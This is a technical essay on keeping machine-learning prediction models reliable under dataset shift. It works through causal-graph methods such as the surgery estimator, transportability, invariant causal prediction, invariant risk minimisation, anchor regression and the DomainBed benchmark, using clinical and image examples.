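Suppose a model correctly predicts that, under ordinary care, 500 patients each have a 10% risk of a complication and another 500 each have a 40% risk. Its AUROC is 0.70. Doctors then give 450 of the high-risk patients a treatment that halves their risk. Only 22% of the high-risk group now have the complication, so the model appears to overestimate their risk by 18 percentage points.

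Leaving out the treated patients doesn't solve the problem, although the remaining patients receive the ordinary care that the model assumes. Only 50 of these 550 patients are from the high-risk group, and the AUROC across all 550 is 0.61. An alarm on AUROC would go off even though neither the disease nor the model has changed.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that a model can stay calibrated even when its AUROC falls. If doctors choose whom to treat using only the model's prediction, 40% of untreated high-risk patients and 10% of untreated low-risk patients still have the complication. Staff can therefore compare predicted and observed risk among untreated patients with the same prediction.

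Doctors usually know more than the model. If they treat the patients who look worst, the untreated ones are healthier than their predictions imply, and the observed risk in the high-risk group might be 30%. Feng and colleagues prove that the alarm remains valid as long as the gap between predicted and observed risk stays constant, because staff look for a change from the usual figure. This assumption fails if doctors come to trust the model more and change how they choose whom to treat.

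When applied to a calculator of the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery, the method raised an alarm for the unchanged model during the Covid-19 pandemic. A continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. The alarm shows when the model lost calibration but not why, since the pandemic changed both the patients and their care.

Another remedy is to weight each untreated patient to also represent similar patients who received treatment. In the example, one in ten high-risk patients went untreated, so each of those untreated patients counts ten times, and the AUROC returns to 0.70. Weighting requires knowing how likely each patient was to receive treatment, which changes as doctors get used to the model. The estimate also becomes erratic as untreated patients become rare, and the method cannot work if doctors treat every high-risk patient.

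## Using a causal graph to predict which features will fail

Comparing a model's accuracy across periods or hospitals reveals a failing feature only after something has changed. With a causal graph, developers can look for features that would fail before that happens, provided they can say which mechanisms might change. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) gives the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer (T) from whether a patient takes aspirin (A) and has chest pain (C). Smoking (K) can cause lung cancer. It also raises the risk of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. The records do not show who smokes. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. The graph has four arrows: K → T, K → A, T → C and A → C.

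Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers, so P(A | K) is an unstable mechanism. The graph shows this with an arrow into A from a selection variable S, which stands for whatever makes one hospital differ from another. A variable with no arrow from S is assumed to have the same mechanism at every hospital. A feature set is stable if S and the target T are independent given its features.

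### Tracing the paths from hospital to disease

We can check this from the graph alone using a rule called d-separation. We first list every path between S and T, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A variable is a collider on a path if two of the path's arrows point into it. A known variable that is not a collider blocks the path. A collider also blocks the path, unless it or one of its effects is known. If every path is blocked, S and T are independent given the known variables.

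The rule for colliders is the surprising one. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) illustrates it with two independent coin tosses. Someone who hears that at least one coin landed tails, and then sees that the first landed heads, knows that the second landed tails. In the same way, admitting people with either broken bones or pneumonia linked these unrelated conditions among the hospital's patients.

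Two paths connect S to T in the aspirin example.

| Features the model uses | S → A ← K → T | S → A → C ← T | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blocked at A | Blocked at C | Yes |
| Aspirin | Open | Blocked at A | No |
| Pain | Open, because pain is an effect of aspirin | Open | No |
| Aspirin and pain | Open | Blocked at A | No |

Where doctors give aspirin mainly to smokers, a patient who takes it probably smokes and so has a higher risk of cancer, but where they give it mainly to non-smokers, taking it indicates a lower risk. Dropping aspirin as a feature and keeping pain does not help, because aspirin relieves pain, so the link between pain and cancer also depends on who takes aspirin. The only stable feature set is the empty one, which means giving every patient the same overall risk.

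If the hospital recorded smoking, conditioning on K would block the first path, and a model using A, C and K would be stable. Adding a variable that blocks the path is the simplest remedy when that variable is available.

### Predicting as if aspirin had been assigned

Subbaswamy and colleagues found a way to keep using both features without knowing who smokes. The joint distribution has four factors:

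P(K) × P(T | K) × P(A | K) × P(C | T, A)

Only P(A | K) differs between hospitals, so they delete it. This is equivalent to imagining that someone had assigned each patient their actual aspirin status without regard to smoking, an intervention written do(A). They call the resulting predictor the surgery estimator because it cuts the arrows into A.

Since K is unrecorded, the remaining factors have to be added up over smokers and non-smokers:

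P(T, C | do(A)) = Σ P(K) × P(T | K) × P(C | T, A) = P(T) × P(C | T, A)

The last factor does not involve K, so it comes out of the sum, and the remaining terms add up to P(T). Hence P(T | do(A), C) is proportional to P(T) × P(C | T, A), and dividing this product by its total over patients with and without cancer gives the probability. Developers can estimate both factors from ordinary records.

Suppose half the patients smoke, and cancer affects 36% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers, or 20% overall. Among patients with cancer, 80% of those not taking aspirin have chest pain and 40% of those taking it. Among the others, the figures are 20% and 10%. For a patient with aspirin and pain, the surgery estimator gives

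(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 50%

At the training hospital, doctors give aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, so 33% of aspirin takers have cancer. An ordinary model in effect uses this 33% where the surgery estimator uses 20%, and predicts 66%. A second hospital gives its smokers a different drug, so only 10% of them take aspirin, compared with 90% of non-smokers.

| Patient | Ordinary model | Surgery estimator | True risk, training hospital | True risk, second hospital |
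|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, pain | 66% | 50% | 66% | 24% |
| No aspirin, pain | 24% | 50% | 24% | 66% |
| Aspirin, no pain | 25% | 14% | 25% | 5% |
| No aspirin, no pain | 2% | 6% | 2% | 11% |

The surgery estimator gives the wrong risk at both hospitals. It is stable in that developers would get the same 50% from either hospital's records, but 50% is the true risk only where doctors prescribe aspirin without regard to smoking. Its benefit appears in the average squared error, where lower is better.

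| | Training hospital | Aspirin for half of smokers and half of non-smokers | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.171 |
| Surgery estimator | 0.141 | 0.130 | 0.119 |
| Overall risk of 20% for everyone | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

At the second hospital, the ordinary model does worse than a model with no features. Its error can reach 0.177 under some aspirin policies, while the surgery estimator's never exceeds 0.145 under any policy. But if the policy stays the same, the surgery estimator does worse, with an error of 0.141 compared with the ordinary model's 0.126.

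For larger graphs, the researchers use the existing ID algorithm, which checks whether the recorded variables are enough to calculate an intervention's effect. Their method tries every combination of the remaining features, discards those that fail this check, and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out training data. They prove that the method finds a stable predictor whenever a stable feature set exists, and sometimes when none does. It can also handle a change in the mechanism of the outcome. In the aspirin example, it would then drop P(T) as well and use only P(C | T, A). Anyone on aspirin with chest pain would get a predicted risk of 80%, which could be far too high where cancer is rare.

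### Tests on simulated data and bicycle rentals

Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the aspirin graph with continuous variables and varied how strongly smoking affected aspirin use. The surgery estimator's error stayed low throughout, while ordinary regression did best near the training environments but had large errors far from them. A competing method, which searches several environments for a stable feature set, should have chosen the empty set but kept every feature in 70% of 500 runs. The test favored stable methods because nearly all the training environments had a strength between −3 and 3, while the test environments ranged from −100 to 100.

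Their test on real data was less favourable. They predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on three seasons of a year and testing on the fourth, which gave eight tests over two years. Nobody knew the true graph, so they proposed a plausible one. The surgery estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three tests, but it beat ordinary regression in only four of the eight, and its average error was slightly higher (34.7 against 33.9). In the third season of the second year it had the highest error of the four methods, 54.8 against 47.7 for ordinary regression. Either the seasons did not differ enough for stability to help or the proposed graph was wrong, and the results don't show which.

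### From moving experiments to moving predictions

Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) introduced graphs with selection variables in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* to study how to apply the results of an experiment in one population to another. A result is transportable if it can be calculated for the new population from the experiment, observations of the new population and the graph. They also suggested that the same analysis could improve prediction.

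Their 2014 paper describes a hypothetical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York. Suppose the treatment helps 10% of younger people and 30% of older people. Half of the people in Los Angeles are older, so it helps 20% overall. If three-quarters of New Yorkers are older, it will help 25% of people there, provided that people of the same age respond the same way in both cities.

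Now suppose that nobody recorded age, only scores on a language test, which tend to rise with age, and that New Yorkers score higher than people in Los Angeles. If they score higher because they are older, the treatment will help a larger share of them than in Los Angeles. If they are the same age but learn the language sooner, it will help 20%, as before. The same scores fit both explanations, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability depends on causal knowledge that is not in the statistics.

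*Transportability of Causal Effects*, a follow-up from 2012, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for transporting a causal effect. This research assumed that some data from the new population were available. Subbaswamy and colleagues studied the harder case in which a developer must finish a model before knowing where it will be used. Such a model has to transfer without adjustment, so they looked for quantities that are the same everywhere. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, extended the theory to features that a model constructs itself.

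### Three ways to remove an unstable arrow

*A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) sorts stable predictors into a hierarchy by how precisely they remove an unstable arrow. An invented example, with a graph like one in the paper, shows the differences. A model predicts infection from a patient's temperature and the dose of a fever drug. Infection raises temperature and the drug lowers it. Doctors give more of the drug to infected patients, but how much more varies between hospitals. A weakened immune system, which the data don't record, makes infection more likely and leads doctors at every hospital to give a higher dose.

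| Level | Distribution | What the model does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional | Ignores both dose and temperature | Ordinary training data |
| 2 | Interventional | Reads the temperature in light of the dose, as if someone had assigned the dose | A graph in which the effect of the intervention can be calculated |
| 3 | Counterfactual | Also uses the dose the patient would have received without an infection | A formula for how the dose responds to infection |

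The first level loses the most information, because using either feature would open a path through the unstable arrow. The surgery estimator, at the second level, can use temperature after correcting for the dose. If each dose lowers temperature by one degree, it makes the same prediction for a patient at 38 °C after one dose as for an untreated patient at 39 °C. But it cuts every arrow into the dose, so it loses the information the dose carries about the patient's immune system. The third level keeps that information by cutting only the arrow from infection to dose. However, researchers often cannot confirm the formula it needs from records alone, since nobody observes the same patient both with and without the infection.

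Every stable predictor at one level can be rewritten as a stable predictor at the level above. So if the third level has no stable predictor, the first two have none either, but the second or third level may have one even when the first does not.

A third-level method can replace an unstable mechanism instead of removing it. In the test-order example, orders for well patients rose from 10% to 60%. Counting each well patient with an order six times, and each without one 0.44 times, makes the old records look as if they came from the new policy. Subbaswamy and colleagues used such weights to train a model against the worst policy their algorithm could find. The algorithm alternates between searching for the policy that most harms the current model and refitting the model to perform better under that policy.

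The researchers compared the levels on 278,947 emergency department visits, 2.3% of which involved sepsis. The unstable mechanism was the habit of ordering lactate tests, which they varied by reweighting the records to create 100 new ordering policies. The ordinary model did worse than all three stable ones when sepsis multiplied the odds of an order by less than about 2.7. The third-level model had the best worst case and almost the same error under every policy. But the second-level model did only slightly worse in its worst case and became more accurate when orders were more closely tied to sepsis, so the researchers suggest it might be the better choice on average.

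The ranking also depended on the error measure. Under log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, the third-level model did worse than the second-level one. All these policies were simulated, and in some, doctors tested healthy patients more readily than patients with sepsis, which few hospitals would do. The experiment shows how the methods behave if ordering habits change by a given amount, but not how much those habits change in practice.

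### What protection costs

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives an example in which the error can be calculated exactly. A model predicts a numerical measure of skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The two causes together give one estimate of this measure, and each symptom gives another, all with an error variance of 1. The best model in training averages the three estimates, which reduces the error variance to 1/3.

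One symptom then shifts by t where the model is used, perhaps because the patients there have a different skin tone. The model's prediction shifts by t/3, which adds t²/9 to its squared error.

| Features used | No shift | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes and both symptoms | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the unshifted symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
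| Both causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Leaving out the unstable symptom gives lower error than the full model once t exceeds about 1.2. Leaving out both symptoms and using only the causes doubles the error again. The causes-only model is safe against more shifts, but it does worse than the full model until t reaches about 2.4. Stability therefore doesn't require using only causal features when some effect of the outcome has a mechanism that does not change.

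*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019), an earlier version of the hierarchy paper, reports a similar trade-off in the bicycle data. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria trained random forests on one season at a time and tested them on that season and the other three. They compared a model that used all the weather features with one that used only humidity and wind speed, which a search across the seasons had identified as stable.

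| Squared error | All features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Same season (median) | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons (average) | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons (highest minus lowest) | 105 | 35 |

The stable model was more consistent but less accurate on average, even in new seasons. The search had also used data from every season, including the test seasons, which a developer preparing for an unknown future could not do.

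Whether stability is worth some loss of performance therefore depends on how large a change developers expect and how much harm a rare, severe failure would do. In a simulation, the same researchers set the strength of an unstable link to 5 in training and drew its future strength at random around that value. The unstable model did better on average than the stable one when the standard deviation of the future strength was below about 3.1, but its worst case was always worse.

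### Features that mix stable and unstable information

The choice so far has been whether to use a feature, but a single feature can carry both stable and unstable information. In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues study models whose features are proxies for the causes and effects of the outcome, rather than the causes and effects themselves. They tried to predict which Americans earned more than $50,000 from their education, commuting time and enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. They trained their models on census data from 2019 and tested them on data from 2021. During the pandemic, many people had started working from home, and people could stay on Medicaid for longer.

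A good proxy in their sense reflects a hidden cause of the outcome. Its relationship to the outcome may not be perfectly stable, but it is still worth using because the more precisely it measures the hidden cause, the less a shift in that cause matters. A bad proxy reflects an effect of the outcome whose mechanism changes. That effect is a collider between the outcome and the source of the change, so using the proxy opens a path between them. An ambiguous proxy reflects hidden variables of both kinds. For example, commuting time may reflect both something lasting about a person's occupation and whether the employer currently allows remote work.

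To separate the two, Mazaheri and colleagues used education, which they considered a good proxy. They trained one model to predict education from commuting time and Medicaid status among people with high incomes, and another among people with low incomes. The final model received these two predictions and the person's actual education, but not commuting time or Medicaid status directly.

This works because education and the unstable information are linked only through income. Among people in the same income group, that link is blocked, so the unstable part of commuting time does not help predict education. A model trained to predict education should therefore pick up only the stable part. The proof assumes that the two parts can be separated and that the hidden variables do not affect one another directly.

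Average accuracy in 2021 across nine states was 69.8% with the split features, 69.2% with education alone and 68.8% with all three original features. Splitting the features was more accurate than using all three directly in five states and less accurate in the other four. The researchers had picked a small set of features to make differences easy to see, so a gain of one percentage point is modest support for the method. Developers also have to know at least one good proxy before they can use the method.

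### One missing arrow

All of these methods except ordinary feature selection on data need people to supply a graph and a list of mechanisms that may change. Recent work still requires both. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026), which constructs ranges meant to contain the outcome with a chosen probability, fixes the graph and the permitted changes before fitting anything. Subbaswamy and colleagues call the need for a known graph the main limitation of their framework, because adding or reversing a single arrow can make a stable predictor unstable.

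The aspirin graph may be missing an arrow from K to C. Doctors give smokers aspirin because smoking raises the risk of heart disease, but heart disease also causes chest pain. Suppose that among aspirin takers without cancer, 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have chest pain, while the figure for those with cancer is still 40%.

P(C | T, A) is now an average over smokers and non-smokers, and the proportion of each depends on the aspirin policy. At the training hospital, 86% of aspirin takers without cancer smoke, so 18% of this group have pain. At the second hospital, only 7% of the group smoke and 6% have pain. For a patient who takes aspirin and has pain, the same formula gives a cancer risk of 36% with the first hospital's records and 62% with the second's. Developers who overlook the arrow will wrongly believe that their estimate is stable and that they have removed the effect of the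 aspirin policy.

Drawing the arrow prevents this mistake, but according to the ID algorithm, the developers can then no longer calculate P(T | do(A), C) from the recorded variables. The only stable prediction left is the overall risk of 20%. To do better, they would need to record smoking.

Records from one hospital cannot reveal the missing arrow, because both versions of the graph link aspirin, pain and cancer directly to one another, so neither implies a testable independence. Comparing them with a second hospital's records could reveal it, if the second set includes diagnoses. Under the original graph, patients with the same disease and aspirin status should have pain equally often at both hospitals, but here the rates are 18% and 6%.

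Leaving out a selection variable causes a similar problem. If the second hospital also asks about pain differently, P(C | T, A) changes even though every arrow between the patient's variables is correct. Developers could guard against this by adding an arrow from S to C, but then they could no longer use pain, and the prediction would again be 20% for everyone. Pearl and Bareinboim note the extreme case, in which every variable has an arrow from S and nothing learned in one population carries over to the other.

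Developers who know only part of the graph can list every graph that fits what they know and look for a predictor that is stable in all of them, though such a predictor may use very little information. Kostin and colleagues propose keeping several candidate feature sets and choosing among them using a few cases with known outcomes from where the model will be used. They point out that no amount of training data alone can establish that a feature set will be stable elsewhere.

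The number of new cases needed is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the candidates. In the skin cancer example, distinguishing the full model from the one without the unstable symptom takes about 40 times as many cases when t is 1.3 as when t is 3. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this dependence. When the candidates' errors are that close, choosing the wrong one does little harm, but partial knowledge of the graph also brings little benefit.

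## Learning stable features from several environments

Developers who cannot draw a causal graph may still have data from several hospitals, countries or years. If a feature's relationship to the outcome differs between them, a training method could learn to avoid that feature without anyone knowing why it differs. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a network learns to recognise the landscape and misclassifies a cow on a beach. But if 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are in pastures and 90% in another's, that difference suggests the landscape is unreliable.

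Researchers often remove this clue by mixing their data. MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, comes from different groups of writers, but its makers shuffled the images so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes. Randomly splitting the Boston intensive care records hid the change of software in the same way.

### Digits with misleading colours

Arjovsky and colleagues used MNIST to build an experiment with a known shortcut. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 "low" and 5 to 9 "high", flipped a random 25% of the labels, and used the result as the outcome to predict. They then coloured each image red or green according to its final label, with a different error rate in each environment, which makes P(colour | label) the unstable mechanism. Shape affects the label and the label affects the colour, so shape is a causal feature and colour an anticausal one.

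| How often the feature gives the right label | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Standard training pools the two training environments, and colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled data. When shape and colour disagree, colour is right in 65% of cases. The most accurate rule for the training data therefore follows colour in every image, and shape affects only how confident the prediction is. This rule is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test.

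The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained this way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in testing. No rule based on shape and colour can be expected to exceed 85% in training, so the network had probably memorised some of the flipped labels. A network given only grey images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in testing, close to the 75% that shape allows.

### Testing every feature set

Invariant causal prediction looks for stable features by testing every possible feature set. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, ask of each set S whether

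P(Y | features in S) is the same in every environment

In the linear version, this means that a single equation, Y = μ + γ · X + noise, fits every environment with the same μ, the same weights γ and the same distribution of noise. Only features in S may have a weight other than zero. The method then reports the features that belong to every set that passes:

reported features = intersection of all sets S that pass

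If the data include all the direct causes of Y and the mechanism that produces Y is the same in every environment, those causes should form one of the passing sets. Any feature that belongs to every passing set must then be a direct cause. The tests can go wrong by chance, but researchers can limit how often the method reports a false cause.

The coloured digits show how cautious this method is. Shape alone passes the test, while colour alone and colour with shape both fail. But the empty set also passes, because about half the labels are "high" in both training environments. Shape and the empty set share no feature, so the method returns nothing. If one environment had contained more high digits, the empty set would have failed and the method would have returned shape. A developer who only wants good predictions could instead choose the most accurate set that passes.

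Passing means only that the data could not rule a set out. In one gene-knockout example, a gene's activity varied more when researchers had disabled other genes, so the empty set failed. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant. The second gene may control the first, or there may have been too little data to detect a remaining difference.

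Testing every set also quickly becomes impractical, since 20 features form more than a million sets. The method requires predefined features, so it cannot work directly on images.

### Turning stability into a training penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn the stable features and the predictor together. It divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. If Rₑ is the average error in environment e, the aim is to

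minimise the sum of Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over all training environments, subject to w being the best possible classifier for Φ in each environment separately

For the usual error measures, a representation meets this condition if the average outcome for given feature values is the same in every environment. Peters and colleagues' invariant causal prediction also requires the spread around that average to be the same. Suppose that X₁ causes Y with a weight of 1, and that the noise in Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in another. Invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ because it predicts Y less precisely in the second environment, but IRM would accept it.

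The exact problem is very hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty. They let Φ produce the prediction itself, such as the log odds of "high", and imagine multiplying it by a number w. Training then minimises

sum over environments of [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero if scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

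A model that follows colour and learns from the pooled digits is 85% confident in every prediction. It is right 80% of the time in the first environment, where the best multiplier for its log odds is 0.80, and 90% of the time in the second, where the best multiplier is 1.27. A model that follows shape is 75% confident and is right 75% of the time in both environments, so its best multiplier is 1 in each and it incurs no penalty. In effect, the penalty checks one aspect of calibration in each environment separately. If Rₑ is log loss, the shape model has the lower total of loss and weighted penalty once λ exceeds about 19.

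Training for the worst environment instead of the average would not have helped, because even in the environment where colour is least reliable, it is right 80% of the time, which is more often than shape.

In the experiment, IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. It lost about 17 percentage points in training but gained 50 in the test, where it came within about six points of the network given only grey images.

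### A compromise for shifts of limited size

IRM with a large λ tries to remove an unstable feature completely, which wastes information if the feature changes only a little. *Anchor regression* (2018) offers a way to set the degree of protection in linear models. If the environments are a few separate groups, such as hospitals, it minimises

(variance of the errors within environments) + γ × (average squared mean error of the environments)

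With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises models that predict too high in one environment and too low in another. In the linear setting, the fitted model has the lowest worst-case error for shifts of the same kind as those in training and up to √γ times as large.

Suppose a model takes a weighted average of two estimates of a patient's blood pressure. Both have random errors with variance 1, but one comes from a device that reads one unit too high at one training hospital and one unit too low at the other. The best weight on that device's estimate is 1/(2 + γ). The table gives the average squared error at a new hospital.

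| Device's shift at the new hospital | γ = 1 | γ = 4 | Device left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

Choosing γ = 4 protects against shifts up to twice those in training and gives the lowest error in the table for a shift of 2. A shift of 4 is beyond that range, but the error is still half that of ordinary regression.

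The method would not help with the coloured digits. The two training environments have the same proportions of red images and of high labels, so the average error is zero in both, whatever weight the model puts on colour. Only the association between colour and label changes, and this penalty does not measure it.

### When the environments cannot expose a shortcut

If colour had predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both training environments, IRM's penalty would also have been zero for a model that predicts from colour, and IRM would have learned the same rule as standard training. Splitting one hospital's data into random halves causes the same problem, because the halves have the same distribution. Splitting by another variable makes the distributions differ, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also make a stable relationship look unstable.

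*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a test of IRM on a version of the digits in which each label had two colours, in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one environment and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM, run with its inventors' code, did no better than standard training. If the two labels shared no colours, this is because colour predicted the label perfectly in both environments, despite the changing ratio.

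Changes in several unstable features can also cancel out. Suppose a disease raises one scanner reading by 3 units and another by 1 at the first hospital, and by 1 and 3 at the second. Neither reading has a stable relationship with the disease, but their sum rises by 4 at both hospitals. IRM will select a model that includes the sum, because the sum is stable across these hospitals and lowers the training error. At a third hospital, where the disease lowers both readings, the model will treat the lower sum as evidence against the disease.

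Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that this is a general problem. They study data in which the outcome shifts some features by the same amount in every environment and others by amounts that depend on the environment. For linear models, IRM finds the best stable predictor only if there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise, the solution with the lowest error always uses unstable features. A solution that uses only unstable features can even have lower error on the training environments than the best stable predictor. The coloured digits have one unstable feature and two environments, which would be enough under this rule. A network that reads chest X-rays might use dozens of details that vary between hospitals, and few developers have data from that many hospitals.

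Their result for non-linear models is less encouraging. They construct a model that uses only stable features on inputs resembling the training data and behaves like standard training everywhere else. When there are many unstable features, the model's penalty is almost zero, and telling it apart from the stable model would take an enormous number of examples. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it relies on the unstable features for nearly every input, and its accuracy can fall close to zero if those features' associations reverse. Similar methods have the same weakness, including those that penalise differences in error between environments. The proof shows that such a model exists and would score well on the training objective, but training may not always find it.

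The practical penalty can also fail in simpler settings. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports variations on the digit experiment, and the penalty failed most clearly in those where colour was stable and shape was unstable.

### Choosing settings without seeing the test

The obvious way to choose λ is to keep the setting that scores best on held-back training images. With the original training environments, a network that relies on colour gets about 85% of those images right, compared with 75% for one that relies on shape. This method therefore favours a λ too small to stop the network from using colour.

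Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both helped to invent IRM, showed how much this matters in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built DomainBed, a set of standard tests for models that must work in new environments, and compared standard training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks, leaving out each environment in turn for testing. The table gives average accuracy in the environments left out.

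| How the researchers chose the settings | Coloured digits, standard training | Coloured digits, IRM | All datasets, standard training | All datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

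IRM had a clear advantage on the coloured digits only when the researchers used labelled images from the test environment to choose its settings. A developer who has such images could train on them. Across all seven datasets, no method beat standard training by more than one percentage point, however the researchers chose the settings.

Part of the reason is that they applied standard training to a large modern network, varied the training images by cropping and recolouring them, and tuned the training carefully. Standard training then beat the best published results they had found on four of the datasets. They note that competing methods might also improve with the same care.

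DomainBed is good evidence that these methods seldom help with a change of visual style, but it is weaker evidence about shortcuts that reverse, as in a hospital where the link between scanner and disease reverses. In six of its seven datasets, the environments differ mainly in how the images look, for example because some are photographs and others are sketches. No feature in those six was designed to point to the wrong answer in the test, as colour was in the seventh.

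### Different data need different constraints

IRM requires the distribution of the outcome given the features to be the same in every environment. Other methods require the distribution of the features themselves to be the same in every environment, either overall or among cases with the same outcome. Shape and colour meet different sets of these requirements.

| What must be the same in both training environments | Shape | Colour |
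|---|---|---|
| P(label given feature), as in IRM | Passes | Fails |
| P(feature) | Passes | Passes |
| P(feature given label) | Passes | Fails |

Half the images are red in both environments, so comparing only P(feature) gives no grounds for rejecting colour. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single constraint of this kind is right for every dataset. The right constraint depends on how the unstable feature came to be associated with the outcome.

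Some methods assume that developers know the unstable feature's value for each training case, such as the colour of each image. The features a model learns should then be independent of colour among images with the same label, because shape and colour are unrelated within each label. Requiring independence across all images would destroy information about shape, because shape and colour are correlated in the full training set. In the original experiment, 67.5% of the red training images and 32.5% of the green ones show high digits.

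The reverse holds in another version of the digits, from *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), where colour depends on whether the label was flipped. Suppose red indicates a flipped label and green an unflipped one, each with 90% reliability. Red and green images then contain the same mix of digits, so requiring independence from colour does no harm. But among images labelled "high", 75% of the red ones show low digits, compared with 4% of the green ones, so requiring independence from colour within each label would destroy information about shape.

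Kaur and colleagues' method applies whichever constraint fits the relationship developers specify. On the original coloured digits, it scored 70.4%, against 30.9% for standard training and 50.0% for IRM. When the researchers also rotated the digits by different amounts in each environment, it scored 54.1%, against 25.2% for standard training and 39.6% for IRM. Guessing would have scored 50%, so even the best result on the rotated digits was poor.

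An experiment with photographs of toy objects, in which the lighting was associated with the type of object, isolated the effect of the constraint. The correct constraint required independence from lighting among objects of the same type in the same environment, and it gave 85.4% accuracy. Dropping the condition on environment lowered accuracy to 79.7%, because each environment contained different toys. Dropping the condition on object type gave 76.2%, and dropping both gave 72.7%.

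These comparisons are fair between methods, but the results are better than a developer could expect in practice, because the researchers chose settings using data that resembled the test environment. Choosing settings this way had also made IRM look good in DomainBed. Unlike IRM, the researchers' method also used the recorded colour or lighting. It requires less knowledge than a complete causal graph does, but people still have to specify how each unstable feature relates to the outcome, because they generally cannot determine this from the data alone.

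### Relearning what a feature means

Even a perfect model that used only stable features would get only 75% of the test digits right. Colour agrees with the label on 10% of them, so a model that predicted the opposite of what colour suggests would be right 90% of the time. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) presents a method for learning how colour relates to the label in the test environment without any labels from it. Flu Trends' successors also relearned how searches related to flu, but they had new official figures every week.

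The method uses the stable model's predictions as provisional labels. In a simplified version, each test image gets the label that its shape suggests. Of the red images, 30% then get the label "high". The developers know that shape is wrong a quarter of the time, so they can correct this figure:

P(high | red) = (0.30 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 10%

The model then combines shape and colour by adding their log odds and subtracting the log odds of the label in general:

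log odds(Y | both) = log odds(Y | stable) + log odds(Y | unstable) − log odds(Y)

For a red image that looks like a high digit, this gives a 25% chance that the label is "high", compared with 75% from shape alone.

The method needs a stable predictor that is better than chance and well calibrated in the new environment. A weak predictor is enough in theory but requires many more unlabelled cases. The stable and unstable features must also be independent among cases with the same outcome. Chest X-rays might break this condition. Severe pneumonia makes the lungs look cloudier and also makes staff more likely to use a portable scanner, so cloudiness and scanner type are correlated even among patients with pneumonia. Adding the log odds from these two features would count severity twice.

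On the coloured digits, the method reached 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled test images. In a simulation that broke the independence condition, it still reached 88.6%, perhaps because the violation was small in the test environment. The gains were smaller on a DomainBed dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where relearning added two to three percentage points in each style. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning.

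A hospital that can label a few cases can instead train a network in the standard way and then retrain only its last layer. The same paper cites research in which this simpler approach beat more elaborate methods on tests with known shortcuts.

### Choosing the constraint automatically

Researchers are now trying to infer from the data which constraint applies. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) considers three possible causal structures, each requiring one of the constraints in the table above. The method measures how badly the learned features violate each constraint and gradually gives more weight to the one they violate least. The reasoning is that a model can satisfy the right constraint and still predict well, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one.

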